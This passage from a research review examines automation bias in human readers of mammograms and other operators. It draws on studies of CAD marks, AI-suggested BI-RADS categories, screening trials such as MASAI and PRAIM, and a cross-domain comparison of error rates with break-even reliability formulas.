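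The 2008 reanalysis guarded against the problem by averaging each reader's ability over both sessions. It also found that the software hindered the top 10 to 20 per cent of readers on cancers of moderate difficulty, which supports a real difference between readers. However, this analysis covered only areas that the software had marked correctly, so missing marks can't explain why these readers did worse. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the best readers found the marks distracting, or had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful feature made them less suspicious.

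The 2013 analysis doesn't establish omission errors either. The software marked 82 per cent of the easy cancers and only 27 per cent of the difficult ones. But when the researchers separated the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect on the highly discriminating readers for either group of cancers.

### Where people look

The forms from the British trial don't record whether a reader overlooked an unmarked cancer or saw it and dismissed it. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eye movements of 47 people with no medical training as they searched for a letter T among Ls while simulated CAD software marked possible targets.

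With the marks, people spent much more time on the marked areas and searched less of the rest of the image, according to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a trade press report. Drew told its reporter that the gain on marked targets roughly balanced the loss on unmarked ones. This is fairly direct evidence that marks can narrow a search, which would explain why people overlook unmarked targets. It does not show how radiologists search a mammogram. They have learned to scan systematically, and a cancer may remain doubtful even after a long look, whereas people can recognize a T as soon as they look at it.

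### When cancers are rare

Half the cases in the 2004 experiment and a third of those in the British trial had cancer, while in real screening fewer than 1 in 100 women do. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an aid, partly because they stop searching sooner. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied the effects of rarity and the aid together in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. They pasted an image of a cancer into normal mammograms and asked untrained volunteers to find it.

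In the first experiment, 24 people searched without an aid. In the second, another 24 searched with the help of a red box that appeared at the same time as the image. When cancers were rare, these participants searched 5,000 images, of which 100 contained a cancer. The box surrounded 60 of the cancers, appeared elsewhere on the image for 20, and did not appear for the other 20. The table shows the percentage of cancers that the participants missed.

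| | Cancer on 50% of images | Cancer on 2% of images |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (first experiment) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere on the image | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, volunteers using the software missed a quarter of the cancers it had not boxed, about 16 percentage points more than people who had no aid. When cancers were common, the difference was only 1 point. The change makes sense because only about 1 in 190 images without a box contained a cancer when cancers were rare, compared with about 1 in 5 when they were common.

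The gains and losses again nearly cancelled out. Across all 100 rare cancers, people with the boxes missed about 11.5 per cent, no better than the 10.2 per cent missed by people without an aid. The two groups were different people, and those with the aid searched five times as many images, so tiredness or boredom may account for some of their misses.

A misplaced box did less harm here than no box. The order reversed in a later experiment, in which volunteers looked for a range of masses instead of one particular cancer. When targets were rare, they missed 24 per cent of the cancers with a misplaced box and 16 per cent of those without a box. Another group, searching without an aid, missed 20 per cent, so the absence of a box did not increase misses in this comparison. But the volunteers with the aid also reported a mass on 32 per cent of the images that had neither a mass nor a box, while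 the unaided group did so on 13 per cent of images without a mass. People who report masses that often will find more of the real ones, which could hide misses caused by relying on the boxes.

The volunteers knew nothing about mammography, had at most ten seconds per image and saw the box from the start, so the percentages are a poor guide to how radiologists would perform. But the experiments suggest that tests with many cancers, like the British ones, could underestimate how much people rely on the absence of marks.

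### Screening in practice

American clinics adopted CAD widely after 1998, and early reports on its effect disagreed. Freer and Ulissey (2001) found that a community breast centre detected more cancers with the software, while Gur and colleagues (2004) found almost no change. In Britain, a randomised trial by Gilbert and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with the software detected about as many cancers as two readers without it.

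Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed more than 200,000 women at 43 US centres over four years, during which seven centres introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists did not recall fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but that change was not statistically significant. Radiologists could have recalled more women because they followed false marks, or because they were still getting used to the software and looked more carefully at everything.

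Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it between 2003 and 2009. During this period, most centres had moved from film to digital images and radiologists had years of experience with the marks. Radiologists found 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it. They correctly cleared 91.6 per cent of healthy women with it and 91.4 per cent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

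Such a null result would occur if gains and losses balanced, so it does not establish that radiologists ignored the marks or that automation bias did not occur outside the laboratory. This example with invented figures shows such a balance.

| Cancers | Number | Found without the software | Found with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 400 | 340 | 352 |
| Not marked | 100 | 50 | 38 |
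| All | 500 | 390 | 390 |

In the example, radiologists find 78 per cent of the cancers with or without the software, yet 12 women go undiagnosed because of omission errors. The totals would be the same if the software had no effect on anybody. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know which of the missed cancers the software had marked, which neither study's comparison of overall rates shows. A null result does limit how large the net harm could be, which is what a clinic deciding whether to buy the software needs to know.

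A poor result would not prove automation bias either, because centres with the software may have seen different women or employed less experienced radiologists. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the results of 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without it. The odds that these radiologists found a cancer were about half as high when they used the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This is the closest the population data come to showing harm, though the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference. The comparison also can't show whether the radiologists missed cancers that the software had left unmarked or dismissed correct marks because so many others had been false.

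## Mammography: when an AI system suggests the wrong category

A CAD mark shows the radiologist where to look but does not classify what is there, whereas a BI-RADS category suggested by a newer AI system is a conclusion about the whole examination. The American College of Radiology maintains the BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) scale, in which each category pairs an estimate of how likely cancer is with a next step.

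| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete assessment | More images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1 | Nothing to report | Routine screening |
| 2 | Harmless finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless, at most a 2% chance of cancer | Another mammogram in about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious, between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suspicious, at least 95% | Biopsy |
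| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

Rating a category 2 mammogram as a 1 changes nothing for the woman, but rating a 4 as a 3 postpones her biopsy by months. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, therefore counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group of categories (1 and 2, 3 alone, or 4 and 5).

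A suggested category is also harder to reject than a mark. A radiologist can dismiss a mark by examining one spot, but to reject a wrongly suggested 2, they have to search the whole image and find something the system overlooked. Because the system always suggests a category, the reader never has to decide what a missing suggestion means, so the errors it causes are commission errors.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

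In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each one, but the experimenters supplied the suggestions themselves through a convincing interface, with a loading screen and a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that had supposedly led to the result. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

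| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced readers correctly rated an average of between two and three of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, and the very experienced readers between five and six. Even the very experienced readers did much worse than when the suggestion was right.

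The gap of about 60 points for inexperienced readers combines what they gained from right suggestions with what they lost to wrong ones. The loss can't be measured separately because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, a limit that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. If inexperienced readers would have got 60 per cent of the categories right on their own, and the two sets of mammograms were equally hard, about 20 of the 60 points would be gain and 40 would be loss.

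The inexperienced readers probably gained a good deal. With right suggestions, people with five months of practice scored almost as well as people with more than ten years, which would be surprising if they had all been relying on their own skill. But wrong suggestions must also have hurt the inexperienced readers substantially, since random guessing among four or five categories would be right 20 to 25 per cent of the time, and radiologists in training should do better than that unaided.

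The error rates also don't show how often readers adopted the suggested category. If the system suggests a 5, the correct category is 2 and the reader chooses 3, the reader is counted as wrong but did not simply follow the suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues therefore calculated a bias score. When the suggested category was too high, the score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

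This may reflect caution as well as trust in the system. A beginner may reasonably accept a warning because they would rather risk an unnecessary biopsy than miss a cancer. Inexperienced readers also overrated the system, giving its accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 mammograms.

The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the readings did not affect any patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the result as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, and does not estimate how much this matters in routine screening. That seems right, because the harm in a clinic also depends on how often the system is wrong and how readers behave when errors are rare.

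### Shifting the category by one

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with an AI system's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. Half of the examinations showed cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

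For some cases the readers saw the suggestion before judging the mammogram, and for others only after making a first judgement. The table shows how often a wrong suggestion led them to a wrong judgement.

| | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Suggestion shown after a first judgement | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

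The first row may overstate the influence of the advice, because radiologists often differ by one category and would sometimes have chosen the wrong one anyway. The second row counts only cases in which the reader changed a correct first judgement, so it is better evidence that the advice caused the error. The 180 cases presumably include some that the reader had already misjudged, so the rate among correct first judgements was probably higher than 33.9 per cent.

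Pesapane and colleagues suggest that clinics might require radiologists to read the mammogram unaided before seeing the AI's output. Their own results give limited support to this idea, since readers who had already formed a judgement followed the wrong suggestion almost as often as those who had not.

The heatmaps seem to have halved the errors, but readers always saw them in the last session. By then they had read the same examinations twice and may have noticed that the AI made mistakes. The estimated reduction in the odds of an error also falls from 62 per cent, based on the counts in the first row, to 44 per cent after the researchers' statistical adjustment. The results by experience come from only two radiologists per group. When the category was shown first and without a heatmap, the least experienced pair followed 41.7 per cent of the wrong suggestions and the most experienced pair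 followed 30.0 per cent.

A radiologist can also change a category for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees explained why they had revised an answer after seeing the AI's output. Some changed the category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A matching AI result may therefore make a reader more certain without a second look at the image. However, these are the trainees' own explanations of their decisions, like the pilots' accounts of the engine fire.

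### A reading list in which half the women have cancer

Commercial systems often give a score and mark suspicious areas instead of naming a BI-RADS category. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested one of these, Lunit's Insight MMG, on mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the 758 women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the mammogram. As in Swedish screening, two of three radiologists read each examination, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They did this without AI and again six weeks later with it.

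In the second session they saw the AI's score for the examination, from 0 to 100, and a mark on any spot scoring at least 10. When the AI was assessed on its own, an examination counted as suspicious if its score reached a threshold set in an earlier study to match the average radiologist in ordinary screening. The table compares the decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened the women. The last two columns, calculated from the same counts, again give sensitivity (d′) and the threshold for recall (c).

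| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original screeners had. Nobody had told them how common cancer was among the women on their list, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised how common it was and lowered their threshold for recall without intending to. The AI then moved their threshold back towards its own, which suited ordinary screening but not this list.

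The radiologists found 16 cancers with AI that they had missed without it, and missed 39 that they had found without it. But they also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, and their d′ went up. It stayed below that of the AI alone, as it did for airport screeners with an explosives detector. (The original screeners had the highest d′ of all, partly because they could also see a woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported.)

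After seeing the AI's suggestion, individual readers changed from flagging an examination to passing it 168 times, and from passing to flagging only six times. In 161 of the 168 cases, they had placed the examination in category 3, where they were least sure. Readers were more likely to withdraw a flag for subtle signs such as distorted tissue than for specks of calcium.

The woman was healthy in 111 of the 168 cases, so deferring to the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. In the other 57 she had cancer. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, a much larger share of such changes would be right. Letting the AI decide a doubtful case can therefore be sensible in a clinic even if it hurts performance in an experiment like this one. This makes it hard to say how much of the loss should be called bias.

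Two of the three radiologists co-wrote the paper, and the session with AI always came second. The average time for the double reading of an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds with AI, but by then the radiologists had seen every image before.

### What readers look at when the AI misses a cancer

If readers miss cancers because they search less, their eye movements should show it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with the Lunit system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

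| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: recalled by readers | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI found suspicious: cleared by readers | 21% | 39% |

These medians mean that the typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone and between five and six with the AI. The readings without AI show that most of these cancers were visible, which Dratsch's experiment could not establish.

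The second row shows the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The AI had wrongly marked these healthy women's mammograms, yet readers cleared more of the women with the AI than without it. One explanation is that the marks carried scores, and a low score beside a worrying patch can reassure a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on the same experiment, describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers judged that she should be recalled without AI, and only two did with it.

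Another explanation is that the readers were less inclined to recall anybody in the second session. If that accounts for the 18-point change among healthy women, and the same shift applied to cancers, 14 of the 32 points lost on cancers the AI missed would remain as an effect of the AI not flagging them. This subtraction is as rough as the one for the British CAD experiment of 2004.

Changes in eye movements were small. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, although Taib and colleagues' abstract reports this for healthy women with false marks and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. These changes seem too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without AI, unless the lost fixations were the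 ones needed to detect them. Some readers may well have looked at the cancer and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it. Averages over a whole image can't settle this because they don't show whether readers looked at the cancer.

In a 2025 experiment, 12 radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 screening mammograms with and without the Transpara AI system (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*; news report by Hall, 2025, in *Mammography Study*). With AI, they looked longer at suspicious areas and distinguished cancers from healthy cases slightly better. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose by 4 per cent. The share of cancers they found and the share of healthy women they cleared did not change significantly.

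*Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* also reports that radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast when they used AI, while average reading times were similar (30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without). They shifted their attention from the rest of the breast to the areas the AI marked as suspicious. This helps when the AI is right, but it could lead them to overlook a cancer the AI missed. The performance results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show how well the radiologists did when it was wrong.

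### Sorting women by risk: the MASAI trial

Outside the laboratory, screening programmes use AI to sort examinations, to support the radiologist during reading, or as a separate reader. The Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI for both sorting and support, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

In the procedure that Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, the Transpara system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists first looked at the images without the AI's marks, then with any marks it had made.

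In an early analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ (not yet spread into surrounding tissue), and some would never have caused harm. In the full trial, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the number of readings by 44 per cent.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. This outcome matters most for automation bias because a cancer that a radiologist clears because of a low AI score may be diagnosed later as an interval cancer.

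| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse and rules out an increase of more than about a fifth, but does not establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive with AI. The counts favour the AI group (38 large tumours against 48, for example), but the researchers presented these differences only descriptively.

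Each half of the trial had about 53,000 women, so the AI group had some 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the two-year window or not at all. The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent includes them, so it overstates how many dangerous cancers the old procedure missed.

These results make it unlikely that automation bias did enough harm in MASAI to cancel the benefits, but they don't show that it was absent. Examinations scored 9 or below had one reader instead of two, and a radiologist who knows how the sorting works can infer before looking that the AI did not rate the examination high-risk. Showing the AI's marks only after a first look protects against a narrowed search, but the radiologist still has that knowledge. If the radiologist missed a few cancers in these examinations that two uninfluenced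 readers would have found, the overall results would not reveal it because of the gain on highly scored examinations.

To measure the loss, researchers would have to run the AI on the mammograms from the other half of the trial as well, and compare what happened to the cancers it scored low in each group. The overall rates can't show the loss, for the same reason they couldn't for CAD in the United States.

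AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* called MASAI the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results. (Its headline is misleading, since interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening did not find.)

### A "normal" label and a safety net: the PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study is larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists independently read each examination. Radiologists chose whether to use an AI-supported viewer, and used it for about 261,000 of the women.

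The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal", and the radiologist saw this label while reading. For examinations it rated highly suspicious, the system showed nothing unless the radiologist judged them unremarkable. In that case, an alert called the safety net marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent after statistical adjustment. They recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3). The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, roughly one in eight of the cancers in the AI group. Because the alert came after the radiologist had made a decision, it could catch a missed cancer without influencing the first search. It could still do harm indirectly if radiologists searched less carefully because they expected it to catch their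 mistakes.

The "normal" label carries a greater risk of automation bias because it reassures radiologists before they have looked at the images. They read examinations with this label considerably faster. This is partly intended, since most of these women are healthy and quick reading leaves more time for difficult cases. But if the AI labels a cancer "normal" and both readers pass it, no safety net appears and no discussion follows. The woman is then recorded as healthy in the study unless someone counts interval cancers, and the 2025 paper did not yet have those data.

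The comparison is also limited because radiologists decided when to use the AI, so the two groups could differ in which examinations they contained and who read them. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's assessment and the radiologists involved, but a randomised trial would not have needed these adjustments.

### AI as a separate reader

Radiologists can't defer to an AI suggestion they haven't seen. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,600 women, the AI read every mammogram alongside two radiologists, who gave their verdicts without knowing the AI's. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it with access to all the information. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported that one radiologist plus the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

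This arrangement protects the first reading from automation bias, but the bias can still arise in the discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), by the same group, examined those discussions. The radiologists recalled about 5 per cent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with about 14 per cent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, about 22 per cent of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3 per cent of those flagged by a radiologist.

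Part of that contrast could arise because the radiologists picked only the most obvious cases from the AI's list. But they appear to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's suggestions than on a colleague's, as airport screeners did when they dismissed correct alarms about explosives. If so, the error to look for in this workflow is a cancer that the AI found but the radiologists dismissed in discussion. Like a cancer missed under a "normal" label, it would be discovered only by following up the women who were not recalled.

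## How the error rates compare across the four kinds of work

In the experiments described in the last five sections, people made the same error as the aid 20 to 100 per cent of the time when it was wrong or failed to alert them. The table lists the main results for flight, process control, luggage screening and mammography, in that order. An empty cell means that nobody did the same task without the aid.

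| Study | Participants | What the aid did | Type of error | Error rate without the aid | Error rate with the wrong or silent aid | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier, Palmer and Degani | Professional crews | Checklist named the wrong engine | Commission | 25% | 75% | +50 |
| Mosier and colleagues | 25 pilots | False fire warning | Commission | | 100% | |
| Mosier and colleagues | The same 25 pilots | Silent about faults | Omission | | 55% | |
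| Skitka and colleagues | 80 students | Silent about events | Omission | 3% | 41% | +38 |
| Skitka and colleagues | 39 students | Wrong instructions | Commission | | 65% | |
| Sarter and Schroeder | 27 pilots | Wrong icing display | Commission (stalls) | 30% | 89% | +59 |
| Bahner and colleagues | Students who had only been warned | Silent about a fault for the first time | Omission | | 80% | |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Wrong diagnosis | Commission | | 74% | |
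| Manzey and colleagues | 56 students | Wrong diagnosis | Commission | 7% | 43% | +36 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 44 students, no early failure | Wrong diagnosis | Commission | | 20% | |
| Huegli and colleagues | Screeners, devices in trays | No alarm for a bomb | Omission | over 46% | 60% | under 14 |
| Huegli and colleagues | Screeners, devices in bags | No alarm for a bomb | Omission | | 82% | |
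| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 film readers | No mark on a film with cancer | Omission | 54% | 79% | +25 |
| Kunar and colleagues | 48 volunteers | No box, cancers rare | Omission | 10% | 26% | +16 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Wrong category | Commission | | 55–80% | |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Category off by one | Commission | | 36% | |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 film readers | AI missed a cancer | Omission | 29% | 61% | +32 |

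The crews' baseline is their error rate with a traditional checklist, and the screeners' baseline is only a rough lower limit.

In all seven comparisons with a measured baseline, people did worse with a wrong or silent aid than without one. None of the seven comes from luggage screening. Its miss rates for bombs that raised no alarm are among the highest in the table, but they are the weakest evidence of an omission effect, because bombs inside laptops are hard to see with or without an aid.

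### Why the raw rates do not form a ranking

The error rates can't be ranked directly because they count different things. The false fire warning has the highest raw rate and Reichenbach's wrong diagnosis the lowest, but Bahner's 74 per cent is 17 of 23 people, each given one wrong diagnosis. Skitka's 41 per cent is an average over six silent failures per student, and Dratsch's radiologists each saw 12 wrong suggestions.

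People learn from failures, so a miss rate averaged over several failures mixes naive participants with wary ones. Bahner's students who had only been warned missed the first unannounced fault 80 per cent of the time and the second 22 per cent of the time. The average, about 51 per cent, describes neither situation. Skitka's students may likewise have missed the first silent failure more often than the sixth. The rate at the first failure is the relevant one for an airline that wants to know what will happen when a dependable system fails for the first time in years, while the later rates matter more to a clinic whose software errs every day.

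The participants also differ, from undergraduates using a joystick to radiologists with ten years of practice. Since the professionals and the students mostly did different tasks, the table can't separate the effect of training from that of the task.

Subtracting the baseline removes only part of the problem, since it leaves different amounts of room to get worse. Unaided students missed 3 per cent of Skitka's silent events, so an aid could have added up to 97 points. Unaided readers missed 54 per cent of the unmarked cancers, which leaves at most 46. One way to adjust for this is to divide the difference by the share that people got right on their own. By that measure, the silent aid cost Skitka's students 39 per cent of their correct responses and cost Alberdi's readers 54 per cent, so the smaller difference in points becomes the larger effect. (The calculation assumes that anyone who errs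 alone would also err with the wrong aid.)

Targets were far more common in most of the image experiments than they are at work. A missing box impaired Kunar's volunteers far more when cancers were rare than when they were common. Taib's 32 points come from a set with many cancers, so a missing box could have a larger effect in real screening. Wrong alarms may do less harm there, because people learn to doubt alarms that are mostly false.

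Many of the aids were also much less accurate than the ones people use. Alberdi's software correctly marked only 10 of 30 cancers, although in general use it marked up to 90 per cent. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in Taib's set. The icing display was right only 70 per cent of the time, according to *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), written by the team that developed the system. A better aid would be wrong less often, but people might check it less, so each failure could do more damage.

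The harm an aid does depends on how often it is wrong and how much it raises the error rate when it is. A display that is wrong on 30 per cent of approaches and raises the stall rate by 59 percentage points on those approaches causes about 18 stalls per 100 approaches. The diagnostic aid in Manzey's experiment was wrong on one fault in 19 and raised the error rate by 36 percentage points when it was, causing about 2 wrong repairs per 100 faults. Neither figure accounts for the errors the aids prevented.

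### The reliability at which an aid stops helping

To include those, let u be the error rate without the aid, g the rate when the aid is right (good advice), b the rate when it is wrong (bad advice), and w the share of cases on which it is wrong. The error rate with the aid is then

(1 − w) × g + w × b

The aid helps if this is smaller than u. Multiplying out gives g + w × (b − g) < u, and therefore

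w < (u − g) / (b − g)

In the icing experiment, pilots stalled on 30 per cent of approaches without the aid, 18.08 per cent when it was right and 88.89 per cent when it was wrong. The aid therefore reduces stalls only if it is wrong on fewer than about 17 per cent of approaches ((30 − 18.08) / (88.89 − 18.08)). For early buffets, the corresponding rates were 20.56, 7.87 and 73.61 per cent, which puts the threshold at about 19 per cent.

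The display in the experiment was wrong 30 per cent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts stalls on about 39 per cent of approaches, compared with 30 per cent for pilots without a display.

The 17 per cent is less exact than it looks. Bragg and colleagues report that four of each pilot's 20 approaches had no ice. The unaided percentages, 30.00 and 20.56, match 54 and 37 of the 180 approaches flown by nine pilots, but they match no whole number of the 144 approaches with ice. The baseline therefore seems to include flights on which ice could not have caused a stall, and the unaided stall rate on icy approaches may have been as high as 37.5 per cent. That would raise the break-even point to at most 27 per cent, which the display still failed to meet.

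The formula also uses one unaided error rate for all cases, although aids tend to fail on hard ones. If researchers know the unaided rate separately for the cases where the aid is right and where it is wrong, they can calculate the gain G from right output and the loss L from wrong output, both in percentage points. The aid then helps as long as

w < G / (G + L)

With a single baseline, G + L equals b − g and the two formulas agree.

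| Task | Gain when the aid is right (points) | Loss when it is wrong (points) | Break-even point | How often the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing, stalls | 11.9 | 58.9 | 17% | 30% |
| Icing, early buffets | 12.7 | 53.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Skitka's monitoring task, all events | 12.7 | 51.6 | 20% | 12% |
| Manzey's fault diagnosis | 9 | 36 | 20% | 5% |
| Kunar's rare cancers, misses only | 4.6 | 10.1 | 31% | 40% |

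In the first four rows, a wrong output raised the error rate four to five times as much as a right one lowered it. This is largely because people who already do a task well make few errors for good advice to prevent, while bad advice can cause many. Skitka's unaided students missed only 3 per cent of the silent events. If all events had been that easy to notice, even an aid whose right alerts removed every miss would have stopped helping once it failed to flag about 7 per cent of them.

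The break-even points assume that people behave the same way however reliable the aid is, but evidence from airports and process control suggests they don't. Screeners followed more of an aid's alarms when more of them were true, and Reichenbach's students made fewer commission errors after the aid had failed once early on.

If pilots grew suspicious of an unreliable icing display and stalled on only 60 per cent of the approaches where it was wrong, the break-even point for stalls would rise from 17 to 28 per cent. If years of good service instead led every pilot to follow the display, and they stalled every time it was wrong, the point would fall to about 15 per cent. A break-even point estimated with an unreliable aid may therefore be too high for a reliable one.

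Suspicion can also make people reject good advice, as the screeners did when they dismissed correct alarms on bare explosives. That raises g and shrinks the gain. McGuirl and Sarter point out in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that operators usually know only how reliable a system is overall, which makes it difficult to decide case by case whether to follow it. Such operators can become more sceptical of all the aid's recommendations, but they can't limit their scepticism to the wrong ones.

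The formula gives all errors equal weight. That is fair for stalls, but a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. If an error the aid causes is k times as bad as one it prevents, the break-even point becomes G / (G + k × L). If k is 2, the break-even point for stalls drops to about 9 per cent.

### What the systematic reviews found

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction (summarised in the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026). They pooled results and estimated that wrong advice from a clinical decision support system raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 per cent compared with having no system.

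This is a relative increase, so clinicians who made the wrong decision in 20 per cent of cases on their own would do so in about 25 per cent with wrong advice. The smallest comparable increase among the table's seven measured differences is 46 per cent, for cancers without a mark. The error rate in Manzey's experiment rose sixfold.

The two sets of results need not conflict. The pooled estimate comes from only four healthcare studies, three of which gave participants a single task, while Manzey's students also had to record gas levels and respond to icons. The possible increase is also smaller where people already err often without the aid. If they err 54 per cent of the time, the largest possible relative increase is 85 per cent. No single ratio, including the 26 per cent figure, would apply to every task.

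The 2012 review also describes a study in which Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians using a diagnostic system gave up a correct decision for wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. Pesapane's radiologists did the same in a third of cases, but that figure counts only cases with a wrong suggestion, while the 6 per cent seems to refer to all cases, including those where the advice was right.

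Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, typically in diagnosis, where checking the aid was complicated. Much of the earlier research had tied the bias to juggling several tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, for example, concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The results in the table partly support Lyell and Coiera, since film readers had nothing else to do and still missed more cancers when the software gave no prompt.

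They also found that studies reported the bias in very different ways, and that few gave the statistical significance of the effect compared with a control condition. The table's empty cells show the same weakness in the evidence.

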